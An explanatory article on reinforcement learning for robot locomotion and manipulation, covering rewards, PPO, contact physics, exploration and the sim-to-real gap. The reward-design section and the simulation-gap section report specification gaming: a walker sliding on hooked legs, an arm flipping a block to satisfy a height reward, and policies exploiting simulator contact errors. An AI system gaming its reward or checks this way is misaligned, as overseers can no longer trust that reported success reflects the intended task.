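# Reinforcement learning for robot control: why fluid locomotion and manipulation are hard, and how well the forecasts for capable robots are supported

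## How a robot learns to move

Controlling a robot means deciding, many times a second, how hard each motor should push. For most of the history of legged robots, engineers wrote the controllers by hand, using equations for balance and rules for where each foot should land. Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces much of that work with trial and error. A program tries movements, receives a numerical score for them, and gradually shifts towards those that score well. Training produces a *policy*, a function (nearly always a neural network) that turns what the robot senses into what it does next.

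Policies trained this way can make robots run, climb stairs and get up after a fall. Yet few robots of any kind can do varied manual work in an unfamiliar place without human help, and forecasters disagree about when that will change. The reasons they disagree begin with how the training works. Most of it can be explained with the example of a four-legged robot that an operator commands to walk forward at 1 metre per second.

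### Observations, actions and motors

ANYmal is a dog-sized robot of about 32 kg that researchers at ETH Zurich have used for much of their work on learned walking. Each of its four legs has three motorised joints, so the policy controls twelve degrees of freedom (independent ways in which a joint or body can move). The set-up described here comes from *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021). By 2024, when Ha, Lee and colleagues published the review *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, most new work on legged robot learning built on the code from the 2021 paper.

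The *observation* is the list of numbers that the policy receives at each step. For ANYmal, it consists of 48 numbers: the body's speed in three directions, its three rates of rotation, the direction of gravity relative to the body, the command (forward, sideways and turning speed), the angle and speed of every joint, and the policy's previous output. For rough ground, Rudin and colleagues added 108 measurements of terrain height around the robot.

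The *action* is a set of twelve target angles, one per joint, which the policy issues 50 times a second. A much faster loop in the motors, running at around 1,000 times a second on many robots, converts each target into a torque, or twisting force:

$$\tau = k_p\,(q^* - q) - k_d\,\dot q$$

Here $q^*$ is the target angle, $q$ the measured angle and $\dot q$ the speed of the joint. The gain $k_p$ acts like the stiffness of a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and $k_d$ acts like a damper. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues set $k_p$ to 50 newton-metres per radian and $k_d$ to 0.1 on ANYmal. A joint at rest a tenth of a radian (about six degrees) short of its target therefore gets 5 newton-metres of torque. The spring is soft enough that the joint generally doesn't reach its target. Trained policies use this to produce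 force, by setting a target beyond where the foot can go so that the leg presses harder on the ground.

An observation contains only part of the full *state*, which is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next. No sensor on ANYmal measures how slippery the floor is or how much a payload weighs. Engineers call such a problem partially observable, and the usual remedy is to give the policy a short history of measurements from which it can infer what is missing. Hwangbo and colleagues found that a few hundredths of a second of joint history was essential for learning to walk, and suspected that it showed when a foot had touched the ground.

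### Reward and return

The *reward* is the score for a single step. Engineers usually build it as a weighted sum of terms, some that pay for the task and some that charge for bad habits. These five come from the longer list in *Bridge the Gap* (2025), a study of quadruped walking:

| Term | Formula | Weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | $\exp(-\lVert v_{xy} - v_{xy}^*\rVert^2 / 0.25)$ | 2.0 | match the commanded speed |
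| Bounce | $-v_z^2$ | 2.0 | keep the body from bobbing |
| Effort | $-\lVert\tau\rVert^2$ | 0.0002 | use little torque |
| Joint acceleration | $-\lVert\ddot q\rVert^2$ | 0.00000025 | avoid shaking |
| Action rate | $-\lVert\dot a\rVert^2$ | 0.01 | change the targets gradually |

A robot commanded to walk at 1 m/s receives a reward of 2.0 from the speed term at each time step if it walks at exactly that speed. It receives 0.74 at half that speed and 0.04 if it stands still.

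Training maximises the *return*, the discounted sum of rewards over time, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Rudin and colleagues used 0.99. At 50 steps a second, the weight of a reward then halves about every 1.4 seconds, so a stumble one second ahead matters a good deal and an event a minute ahead has almost no effect, which is harmless for walking.

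### Learning from better and worse attempts

During training the policy outputs a probability distribution over actions, in effect a preferred set of joint targets plus random noise. The noise supplies the trials. The policy gradient, the starting point of *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), turns the results of those trials into a change in the network:

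$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$$

$\theta$ denotes the network's adjustable parameters, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$ is the probability the policy gives to action $a_t$ after observation $o_t$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction to nudge the parameters to make that action more probable. The *advantage*, $A_t$, estimates how much better the outcome of the action was than the usual outcome from that situation, which a second network, the critic, learns to predict. Dividing the sum by $N$ averages over a batch of $N$ steps of experience, and $g$ is the resulting nudge to the parameters.

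A robot can learn a good leg swing without anyone specifying what one looks like. Suppose ANYmal happens to swing a foreleg slightly further than usual, and over the next second it tracks its target speed of 1 m/s more closely than the critic predicted. The advantage is positive, so the update makes that swing more likely in similar situations. If the robot stumbles instead, the update makes the swing less likely.

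A large update can ruin a policy, because the experience it is based on came from the old policy and no longer applies once the policy has changed a lot. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced by Schulman and colleagues, removes the incentive for large changes. Once an update has made a well-rewarded action about 20% more probable than before, increasing its probability further brings no benefit in training. The program can then safely take several passes over the same batch of experience. On seven simulated control tasks, scored so that 0 matched a random policy and 1 the best result, PPO averaged 0.82, while the same method without the limit averaged −0.39.

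PPO became the default algorithm for robots, though it now has competition. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) used algorithms that reuse old experience, which PPO discards after each update. They trained a humanoid to walk on rough ground under repeated pushes in 15 minutes on one graphics card, and it performed much better than PPO did with the same training time.

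### Why the trials happen in simulation

At each step of simulated training in *mjlab*, a toolkit presented by Zakka, Liao and colleagues (2026), the program applies the policy's action, advances the physics, checks whether the robot has fallen, computes the reward, resets any robot that failed, sometimes issues a new command or a shove, and assembles the next observation. Rudin and colleagues ran this kind of loop on 4,096 simulated ANYmal robots at once. Each robot ran for 24 steps between policy updates, and after 1,500 updates, which took less than 20 minutes, the robots could climb stairs.

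That adds up to about 147 million steps, or 34 days of continuous walking for a single robot. Harder skills take longer. Hwangbo and colleagues needed 79 days of simulated time, which took eleven hours to compute, to teach ANYmal to right itself after a fall. A real robot would spend much of that time crashing, because half-trained policies move erratically. Falls break parts, and someone has to stand the robot up after each one. With a robot arm, someone also has to reset the scene, for example by putting a dropped cup back on the table before the next attempt.

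Robots can still be trained in the real world. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) trained a quadruped from scratch on grass, mulch and a hiking trail in about 20 minutes per terrain, using an algorithm that learned far more from each step. Simulation remains the usual choice because it is cheap and nothing breaks, but a policy trained in simulation can perform worse on the real machine. Engineers commonly counter this sim-to-real gap with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics and images during training. Ha and colleagues also warn that the label "model-free", which the field applies to PPO and similar algorithms, can mislead, because the simulator that supplies the training data is itself a physics model even though the algorithm contains no physics.

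### How rewards go wrong

In the reward table, walking at the commanded speed earns about 1.96 more per step than standing still. If an engineer raises the penalties enough to outweigh that margin, the best policy is to stand still. Hwangbo and colleagues found that high penalties on torque and joint speed produced a robot that stood still, while low penalties produced unnatural motion. They solved this by starting the penalties at 30% of their final strength and raising them during training, so that the policy learned to walk first and then refined its gait.

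Leaving a term out of the reward can do as much damage. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained a quadruped with a reward for matching the target speed, a bonus for staying up and a penalty for energy use. When they removed the energy penalty, every policy tapped its feet at high frequency, a gait that can burn out real motors. With it, the robot walked at 0.375 m/s, trotted at 0.9 m/s and bounced at 1.5 m/s, although the reward did not specify a gait. Sheep and horses change gait with speed in much the same way. A trot is therefore likely at 1 m/s, and Rudin and colleagues' policies did always settle on one, though often with a dragging leg until they adjusted the reward weights. Even with the energy penalty, all ten of Fu and colleagues' training attempts on perfectly flat ground ended in tilted, unstable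 gaits.

Other loopholes are stranger. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) includes a term solely to stop the robot from standing still and collecting the rewards for smooth motion and steady feet. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the floor, and a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The arm's reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over. They worry that stronger learning algorithms make errors in the reward more serious, because these algorithms find loopholes that weaker ones miss.

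How difficult reward design is depends on the task. Seo and colleagues trained humanoids to walk with fewer than ten reward terms, where earlier work often needed more than twenty, so designing rewards for steady walking has become easier. *Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) still calls reward design a key bottleneck. For handling objects, the block-stacking case looks closer to the norm. It is surprisingly hard to write a reward that defines "stacked", even though people can easily recognise when blocks are stacked.

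### Control by design and control by example

An engineer could make ANYmal walk at 1 m/s without any learning. A classical controller treats the robot as a point mass on weightless legs, computes where the next foot must land to keep the mass balanced, plans the foot's path and drives the joints along it. Model-predictive control (MPC) is more general. At each time step, it uses a physics model to predict the next stretch of motion, searches for the forces that minimise a quantity such as deviation from the commanded speed, applies the beginning of that plan and solves the problem again. To keep the search fast enough, engineers usually fix the order of footfalls in advance.

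*PACE* (2026) describes such methods as transparent and physically grounded, but their performance depends on an accurate model and careful tuning. Hwangbo and colleagues compared their learned policy with the best hand-designed controller then available for ANYmal, using the same robot and the same commands. The policy had an average speed error of 0.143 m/s and used 78 watts of mechanical power, compared with 0.231 m/s and 97 watts for the hand-designed controller. They estimated that designing a controller by hand takes months per manoeuvre. Learning reduced that work and shifted it to tuning the reward, which took about two days for walking and a week for getting up.

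Some comparisons overstate RL's advantage. Fu and colleagues' policy used about a third of the energy of an MPC controller at walking pace, but that controller was not designed to save energy, and at 1.5 m/s the two used nearly the same amount. RL and MPC also work well together. Kotecha, Nair B and Kolathaya (2025), in *Real-Time Gait Adaptation for Quadrupeds using Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, note that RL policies often settle into a single gait. They added an MPC-style search over gaits and cut energy use by up to 36%, in simulation only.

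*Imitation learning* trains a policy from demonstrations instead of a reward. Engineers record sequences of observations and the actions an expert took, then train the policy to reproduce those actions. For robot arms, the recordings often come from *teleoperation*, in which a person controls the robot from a distance with a joystick, a tracked glove or a matching pair of arms. (People also teleoperate robots to do ordinary jobs, so a robot shown working in a video may be under human control.) Imitation learning is useful for tasks such as folding a shirt, which people can demonstrate even if they cannot write a reward for them. However, recording demonstrations takes hours of human labour, and small copying errors build up once the robot strays from what the demonstrator did.

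Nobody can steer twelve leg joints by hand 50 times a second, so legged robots learn by imitation in other ways. One is to reward the robot for matching motion capture of a dog or a person. Another is to train a teacher policy by RL in a simulator, with access to hidden facts such as ground friction. A student policy then learns to copy the teacher using only the measurements a real robot has.

### What "fluid" means

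Fluid movement is easy to see and needs several numbers to pin down. Speed is the simplest: how far the robot's actual velocity departs from the command. Energy use has a standard measure, the cost of transport,

$$\text{CoT} = \frac{E}{m g s}$$

where $E$ is the energy spent, $mg$ the robot's weight and $s$ the distance covered. A 32 kg robot that spends 100 joules per metre scores 0.32. Because the measure has no units, it allows comparison between machines of different sizes.

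Researchers measure smoothness by joint acceleration, the share of joint motion at high frequencies (used in *Mind the Phase* (2026)) or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. RL can increase jerk in robot arms. *SmoothVLA* (2026) examined a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a large network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. The version trained on demonstrations averaged a jerk of 0.374 m/s³ on simulated tasks. Further training by RL improved generalisation but raised the figure to 0.402, because the reward depended only on success and not on smooth movement.

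The last item on the list is recovery from disturbance. *AnSER* (2026), a study of humanoid walking, applies 2,000 random pushes in simulation and records how often the robot recovers, how far it drifts, and how long its speed error takes to fall back below 0.05 m/s.

No single metric shows how well a robot moves. A robot that stands still is perfectly smooth, and *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) observes that stable learned gaits are often crouched and inefficient. Averages can also mislead. *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026) computes energy use only for robots that finish the course. This is reasonable, but it can make a policy that fails on difficult ground look efficient, so energy use should be reported with the success rate.

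### Fixed and open-ended tasks

All of these measures suit a predefined task. ANYmal's task is predefined even on rough ground. The terrain varies, but the command is always three numbers, the same formula scores every step, and every attempt can start from a standard pose. Many manipulation experiments are just as fixed. In Zakka and colleagues' cube-lifting task, the policy receives the exact offsets from gripper to cube and from cube to goal, and it is rewarded first for reaching the cube and then for raising it.

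An *open-ended physical task* is manual work whose objects, setting and steps are not fixed in advance, such as tidying an unfamiliar home. The observation can no longer include "the offset to the cube", because the robot must first work out which things are out of place. No short formula can score the result, success may come half an hour after the action that made it possible, and a simulator would have to model the household. Hwangbo and colleagues had already noticed a small version of this difficulty when they found that a network trained in one session learned only one kind of behavior, so walking and getting up needed separate policies.

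## Contact and balance: why the physics is hard to learn

A robot walks by pushing on the floor with its feet and tidies a home by pushing on objects with its fingers. In both tasks, the resulting motion depends on the forces at a few small patches of contact. A limb's motion follows smooth equations while it swings freely, but the equations change abruptly when it touches something. Much of the difficulty of learning either skill comes from that change.

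### What happens at a touch

Contact forces come from atoms and microscopic bumps, which are far too fine to simulate for a whole robot. As Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, explain, simulators therefore reproduce only the visible effects: solid surfaces do not pass through each other, and sliding uses up energy. Two numbers are enough to express the rule against overlap. They are the gap between the surfaces, $\phi$, and the force pushing them apart, $\lambda$:

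$$0 \le \phi \perp \lambda \ge 0$$

The gap is never negative, so the surfaces do not overlap. The force is never negative, so the floor can push a foot but cannot pull it. The symbol $\perp$ means the product of gap and force is zero, so at most one of them can be positive. The floor gives no support to a foot 1 mm above it, but can give any amount once the foot touches.

*Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) describes the resulting graph of force against gap as infinitely steep. Even a perfect measurement of the foot's position would not determine the force on it. The simulator has to solve for the forces at all the contacts together, using the weight and motion of the whole robot.

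Friction has a limit of its own:

$$|f_t| \le \mu f_n$$

Here $f_n$ is the force pressing the surfaces together, $f_t$ is the sideways force and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. While a foot sticks, friction takes whatever value prevents sliding, up to the limit $\mu f_n$. Once the foot slides, friction stays at that limit and opposes the motion. When the 32 kg ANYmal trots, two feet carry about 157 newtons each. On a floor with $\mu = 0.6$, each foot can push sideways with up to 94 newtons. *DiffContact* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) measured $\mu = 0.25$ on a surface coated with boric acid. That lowers the limit to 39 newtons, so a stride that needs 60 newtons from each foot would slip there but not on the first floor.

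Real surfaces also give a little, and some simulators model this with a stiff spring and a damper. *Velocity Level Approximation of Pressure Field Contact Patches* (2021) gives the usual formula, $f_n = \max(0, -k\phi - d\,v_n)$, where $k$ is the stiffness, $d$ the damping and $v_n$ the speed at which the surfaces separate. The gap $\phi$ can become slightly negative, which means the surfaces overlap. At a stiffness of 100,000 N/m, an overlap of 1 mm produces 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10 kg object. A position error too small to see can therefore change the force enough to make a robot drop an object or crush it.

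Soft joints reduce the problem. Hwangbo and colleagues used a joint gain of 50 newton-metres per radian on ANYmal, which makes a foot 0.3 m from the joint behave like a spring of about 560 N/m. The same 1 mm error then changes the force by about half a newton. But a soft limb is less accurate, because it gives way to whatever it presses on. That is usually acceptable for walking, but often not for pushing a plug into a socket.

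### Counting contact modes

Each contact point can be separated, sticking or sliding, and a *contact mode* specifies the state of every point. Ten points allow $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ modes, each with its own equations of motion. Four feet allow 81, and a steady trot uses only a few of them.

The figure of 59,049 is an upper limit. Two corners of a rigid box cannot move independently, so many combinations are impossible. *Grasp Stability Analysis with Passive Reactions* (2021) shows that the number of possible combinations for a rigid body grows polynomially with the number of contacts $m$, much more slowly than $3^m$. *Contact Mode Guided Motion Planning for Quasidynamic Dexterous Manipulation in 3D* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2021) puts the usual number for one object at 50 to 400, few enough for a computer to list them all.

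Even so, handling an object takes a sequence of modes. If 100 modes are available at each stage, five stages allow up to ten billion sequences. This count leaves out the direction of sliding. In two dimensions a contact can slide left or right, but in three dimensions, as *Dynamic On-Palm Manipulation via Controlled Sliding* (2024) points out, it can slide in a continuous range of directions. Cheng and colleagues' planner avoids part of this problem by assuming that fingers never slide on the object, but it needs the object's shape, mass distribution and friction in advance. The reduction in the number of modes depends on the object being rigid, so most of it is lost with cloth.

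### Bodies without motors

Kim and colleagues' 45 kg quadruped has 18 degrees of freedom but only 12 motors, which makes it *underactuated*. The six degrees of freedom without a motor are the movements and rotations of the trunk. To move its trunk forward, the robot has to push backward on the ground with its feet, which cannot pull on the ground and will slip if the push exceeds the friction limit. With all four feet in the air, no joint torque can change the path of its centre of mass. In a trot, with two small feet on the ground, the robot can do little to stop itself tipping about the line between them, so its balance depends on where the next feet land.

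Balance is therefore partly a problem of choosing contacts. Gu (2026), in *Toward Robust, Contact-Aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-Manipulation*, tested a model-predictive controller on the two-legged robot Cassie by pulling the robot with 130 newtons of force. Cassie recovered with a crossed-leg step and then a wide one before returning to normal walking.

Manipulation is underactuated too. Beker and colleagues give the example of a two-jointed arm pushing a loose box. The arm has two motors and the box has none, so the arm can influence the box only through contact.

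Delay makes both problems worse. In a simple model, the robot is a point mass balanced at height $h$ on a weightless leg. Once it starts to fall, its lean grows by a factor of about 2.7 every $\sqrt{h/g}$ seconds, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of 0.5 m, that is 0.23 seconds. Kim and colleagues' policy acts every 25 milliseconds, during which the lean grows by about 12%. If sensing, computation and motor response together took 100 milliseconds, the lean would grow by 56% in that time, so a walking policy has to anticipate the body's motion.

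Contact leaves even less time. A fingertip closing at 0.1 m/s travels 2.5 mm in 25 milliseconds. Pressing that far into a surface with a stiffness of 100,000 N/m would produce a force of 250 newtons if nothing else gave way. In practice, soft joints and the fast motor loop have to absorb the impact before the policy can react.

### Learning across a jump

PPO estimates from random trials how to change a policy. A *differentiable simulator* instead calculates the exact derivative of the outcome with respect to each action, which a program could use to improve the policy directly. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) found in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* that contact can make this method fail.

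Suppose a fingertip must travel 10 mm to press a button, and the reward is 1 for pressing it and 0 otherwise. The policy currently aims for 5 mm. The exact derivative is zero, because a travel of 5.1 mm misses as well. Now add random noise with a standard deviation of 5 mm. About 16% of trials press the button. If the policy aims for 6 mm instead, about 21% do. The average reward rises smoothly as the aim moves towards the button, even though the reward of any single trial jumps from 0 to 1. In symbols, training improves

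$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_w\,[f(\theta + w)]$$

where $\theta$ is the aim, $w$ the noise, $f$ the reward for one trial and $\mathbb{E}_w$ the average over the noise. PPO can follow this slope because it compares the results of trials and never differentiates the physics. Averaging the exact derivatives from the same noisy trials still gives zero, however many trials there are.

Replacing the jump with a steep ramp, as a stiff contact spring does, makes the exact derivatives correct on average, but an estimate from a limited number of samples can still be far off. Suh and colleagues give the example of a quantity that equals $1/\beta$ with a small probability $\beta$ and is otherwise 0, so its true average is 1. If $\beta$ is one in a thousand, about 90% of batches of 100 samples contain only zeros. Each of these batches gives an estimate of 0, with no variation between samples to indicate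 an error. Suh and colleagues call this problem *empirical bias*.

They tested both kinds of gradient on small simulated tasks. When one block had to push another to a target, exact gradients worked better with a soft contact spring, but sampled gradients worked better with a spring 100 times stiffer. In a task where one object dragged another by friction, exact gradients improved performance faster at first but then made it worse, because they carried no information about the point where the object would slide off. In a tennis-like game, a policy trained with exact gradients still missed many of the balls, while one trained with sampled gradients returned balls from different starting positions.

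Bias is less clearly the main obstacle for whole robots. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated the experiments and confirmed the bias in several of the small tasks. They then trained two standard simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the one-legged Hopper, with contacts 10 and 50 times stiffer than usual. The robots learned well from a mixture of exact and sampled gradients, weighted at each time step towards whichever was less noisy, without any special check for jumps. The main difficulty on these robots was noise in the gradients.

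Sampled gradients are noisy as well, and reducing that noise takes trials. Suh and colleagues show that the variance of the sampled gradient is at most

$$C\,\frac{Hn}{N\sigma^2}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in the task, $n$ the number of inputs receiving noise, $N$ the number of trials and $\sigma$ the size of the noise. $C$ depends on the policy and the size of the returns. Longer tasks and more joints can therefore require more trials. So can precision: for the same $C$, halving the noise means four times as many trials to keep the same bound. Delicate work needs small noise, since a large random movement knocks the cup over.

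Recent work shows how serious the problem can be, at least for walking. Kim and colleagues observe that the exact gradient is calculated as if a planted foot will stay planted, so it gives no direction towards lifting or sliding it. When they trained a simulated quadruped with this gradient and didn't prescribe a gait, its feet didn't keep up with its body and it fell in nearly every run. They then kept hard contact in the simulation and smoothed it only when calculating the gradient. The robot learned to trot in 1.8 minutes from about 100,000 samples, while PPO needed 17.7 minutes and about 10 million samples. The new policies also worked on the real robot, which crossed scattered debris and recovered from pushes.

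Softening the contacts in the simulation is simpler, but it can ruin the policy. Aditya, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bundled Contact Gradients*, trained a simulated humanoid to run, jump, fight and dance, then moved each policy to a second simulator. The humanoid fell in all 20 runs after training with the softest contacts, but in none after training with the stiffest. To make learning possible with stiff contacts, they averaged the gradients from ten slightly different copies of the robot whenever a foot hit the ground hard. This method needed less than a tenth of the samples that PPO did, and the motions worked on a real humanoid.

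So random sampling is useful even when exact gradients are available. The benefit also extends beyond RL. *Global Planning for Contact-Rich Manipulation via Local Smoothing of Quasi-dynamic Contact Models* (2022) found that smoothing over contact modes made it practical to plan complicated manipulation motions. But Kim and colleagues and Aditya and colleagues both leave manipulation to future work, so their gains may not carry over to robot hands.

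### Rewards that random motion almost never reaches

Noise helps only if some trials reach the reward. In the button example, reducing the noise from 5 mm to 1 mm lowers the success rate from 16% to about one trial in 3.5 million. Until one succeeds, every trial scores zero and the policy has nothing to learn from, which is called the *exploration problem*.

Learning is even harder when a task needs several contacts in the right order. If random motion has a one in 100 chance of producing each of five required contacts, and the chances are independent, the full sequence occurs on average once in ten billion attempts. Rudin and colleagues' training run for climbing stairs contained 147 million steps. Walking avoids this problem because a robot that moves at half the commanded speed receives part of the reward, so the learning algorithm can improve on even a clumsy lurch forward.

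Some useful motions are even harder to find by chance. Sliding a book across a table requires the gap between them to stay at exactly zero. *Enhancing Dexterity in Robotic Manipulation via Hierarchical Contact Exploration* (2023) notes that a planner sampling object motions at random has zero probability of producing such a motion. The paper's own planner therefore chooses a contact mode first, such as sliding, and then looks for motions within that mode. A robot that presses down on the book has an easier job because the table stops the book from going lower, but the robot still has to discover that pressing and pushing together are useful.

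Cheng and colleagues give an example in which the order of the steps is essential. An object sits in a box, and the gaps beside it are too narrow for two fingers. Their planner pushes on the top of the object to widen one gap, slides the object up the side of the box with the fingers, and only then grasps it. A policy rewarded only for removing the object would have to find the whole sequence by chance, starting with a push that does not lift the object.

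Engineers can reward intermediate steps, as in Zakka and colleagues' cube-lifting task, but only if they know the steps beforehand. The other common remedy is to use demonstrations, which start the policy near a sequence of actions that works.

### Walking and handling compared

In walking, the same few contacts repeat several times a second. The ground mostly stays still, and a policy that can take one good step has most of what it needs for the next. If one foot slips, another lands a moment later. Manipulation involves more contacts, which change during the task, and the object being handled moves. Its weight, friction and stiffness are often unknown until the robot touches it.

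Handling has one advantage over running in that the robot often has time to work out what to do. A robot arm bolted to a table does not fall over when it stops, and many objects stay put if left alone, but a running robot can't stop halfway through a stride. Cheng and colleagues assume in most of their motion plans that the object is always in balance, which they consider inherently safer. For a simple job, such as picking up a wooden block, handling may well be the easier problem.

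Legged robots can evidently cope with a good deal of uncertainty about the ground. Policies that Kim and colleagues trained on flat ground still crossed scattered debris, and Gu reports a humanoid crossing sand, uneven terrain and a board covered with poppy seeds or olive oil. Loose rubble is harder because the ground can move. A stone may shift only after the robot has put its weight on it, and a leg may touch several stones at once. Walking on rubble therefore has many of the difficulties of handling objects, and the robot may also fall.

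Cloth is hard to handle mainly because it can move in so many ways. Six numbers describe a rigid box's position and orientation, but a towel simulated as a 50-by-50 grid of points needs 7,500, and it can fold over and touch itself almost anywhere. Force is less of a problem, because a 1 mm error barely changes how hard the cloth pushes back. Other soft objects fall between rigid boxes and cloth. Gu had a humanoid turn a pillow and carry a yoga ball using its arms and chest, and found that success depended on where the robot made contact and how much force it applied, as well as on its motion.

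A stuck lid is hard for a robot to open, even though the task involves few contacts and little motion. Suppose it takes 3 newton-metres to loosen a lid with a radius of 4 cm. The fingers must supply 75 newtons of sideways force in total. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, they have to squeeze with 150 newtons, and if the lid is wet and the coefficient drops to 0.25, they need 300. The robot knows neither the torque nor the friction in advance, and a camera shows no change while the torque builds up. Touch sensing can help by detecting the first slip, but the robot must still tell whether the lid is turning or its fingers are slipping, because it should use less force if the lid is turning and grip tighter if its fingers are slipping. When the lid comes loose, the resistance drops suddenly and the joints release their stored energy, possibly before the policy chooses its next action.

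## The gap between simulation and reality

A robot that practises opening jars in simulation works on lids whose friction somebody guessed, often with motors that respond instantly. When the same policy runs on a real robot, it usually does worse. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, define the gap in performance as the difference in expected return for one policy in the two settings:

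$$G(\pi) = |J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$$

$J$ is the return averaged over many attempts, and researchers often use the success rate in its place. *FetchMan* (Rayyan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a humanoid to walk up to a bowl and pick it up. The policy succeeded in 83% of simulated attempts and 73.3% of real ones, a gap of 9.7 percentage points.

The size of the gap depends on the policy as well as the simulator. Inaccurate colours in a simulator, for example, don't affect a walking policy that uses no camera. A small gap doesn't make a policy good, and it means little without the real-world success rate, since a policy that fails every attempt in both simulation and reality has a gap of zero.

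### Where the differences come from

Some simulation errors are incorrect values, such as a box that weighs 300 grams in simulation but 400 in reality, or a floor that is more slippery in reality. Others come from equations that leave out part of the physics. Many simulators assume that a motor delivers the commanded torque at once, but real motors lag, gears have slack, and a battery under load supplies less voltage, which lowers the maximum torque. Sensors, computers and communication add further delay. In the point-mass example, a falling robot's lean grew by 56% in 100 milliseconds, so a policy trained without delay would be responding to an outdated lean.

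Contact models also introduce errors. The textbook *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a simulator with soft contacts, which can let a part slide into a tight hole where a real part would jam. RL makes this worse because it can favour policies that exploit such errors, for instance by relying on a contact that sticks when it should slide. Replaying the policy's motions with a smaller time step or slightly different contact settings takes little compute and exposes many of these exploits.

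Simulated camera images differ from real ones in lighting, texture, blur and lens distortion, and real depth cameras lose data on shiny surfaces. Xue, Ben and colleagues (2025) found in *VIRAL* that camera angles also varied between units of the same humanoid, the Unitree G1, and could drift over time on a single robot. Touch is even harder to simulate. Many touch sensors use a small camera to record how a soft skin deforms, and their readings depend on surface texture too fine for the files that describe simulated robots and objects.

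A simulator also leaves things out, such as a pet that gets in the robot's way. Its test of success can be too lenient. *Physical AI* describes a test that counts an insertion as complete when the part reaches the right depth, even if the part would not hold in a real fixture.

Engineers can find out which error matters by sending the same recorded commands to the real and simulated robots and comparing the motions. If a real joint lags behind the simulated one, the motor model or the delay is probably wrong. If the joints match but the real object slides further than the simulated one, the friction or contact model is the more likely cause. If everything matches and the policy still fails, the problem may be in what the robot senses.

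### Correcting the simulator

*System identification* adjusts a simulator's physical parameters to fit measurements of the real robot. The G1's three-fingered hand has high gear ratios, which made its simulated fingers move quite differently from the real ones. Xue, Ben and colleagues recorded the real hand closing and opening, replayed the same commands in simulation, and adjusted the stiffness, damping and effective inertia of the simulated fingers until the joint movements matched.

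However, the measurements may not determine the simulator's parameters. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a block can resist a push because of its weight, high friction, or both. A 10-newton push gives nearly the same acceleration, about 1 m/s², to a 1 kg block with a friction coefficient of 0.92 and a 2 kg block with a coefficient of 0.41. A simulator with the wrong pair of values would match the measurement at 10 newtons but not at 20, where the lighter block accelerates almost twice as fast. The calibration data therefore need to include pushes like those the robot will make in use.

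Tuning a simulator's parameters can't correct an equation that has the wrong form. For example, no friction value makes an ideal motor behave like one with complicated delays. In 2019, Hwangbo and colleagues replaced the motor equations with a neural network that learned from the real motors what torque each command would produce. The rest of the simulator still used ordinary rigid-body physics. Policies trained in this hybrid simulator ran on ANYmal with no further training on the real robot, which is called *zero-shot transfer*, and could get up after a fall.

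ASAP, a method from 2025 that He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, include in their survey, goes further and learns a correction from the policy's own real runs. Engineers first train a policy in simulation and record what happens when the real robot follows it. A second network then learns an adjustment $\Delta$ to each action, so that the simulated robot ends up where the real one did:

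$$f_{\text{sim}}(s,\; a + \Delta(s,a)) \approx s'_{\text{real}}$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a$ the action, $f_{\text{sim}}$ the simulator's prediction of the next state and $s'_{\text{real}}$ the next state on the real robot. Suppose the real ankle moves less than the simulated one for the same command. The correction shrinks ankle commands inside the simulator, so with more training there the policy learns to give larger ones. The engineers then remove the correction and run the policy on the robot. ASAP produced agile whole-body movements on a G1. But the correction is based on motions the robot has already made, so it may be wrong for very different ones.

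### Training on many simulators at once

Some error always remains. *Domain randomisation* deals with it by training one policy on many versions of the simulator. At the start of each attempt, the program draws a set of simulator settings $\xi$, such as mass, friction, delay and lighting, from ranges that an engineer has chosen. Training then looks for the policy parameters $\theta$ with the best average return:

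$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,[J(\theta, \xi)]$$

If the real robot behaves like some member of this family, the policy has a good chance of coping with it. For example, in *SimVLA* (2026), a study of mobile robots in kitchens, object weights range from 0.1 to 0.5 kg, the camera tilts by up to 5 degrees and shifts by a few centimetres, cabinet heights vary around 85 cm, and objects can be any colour.

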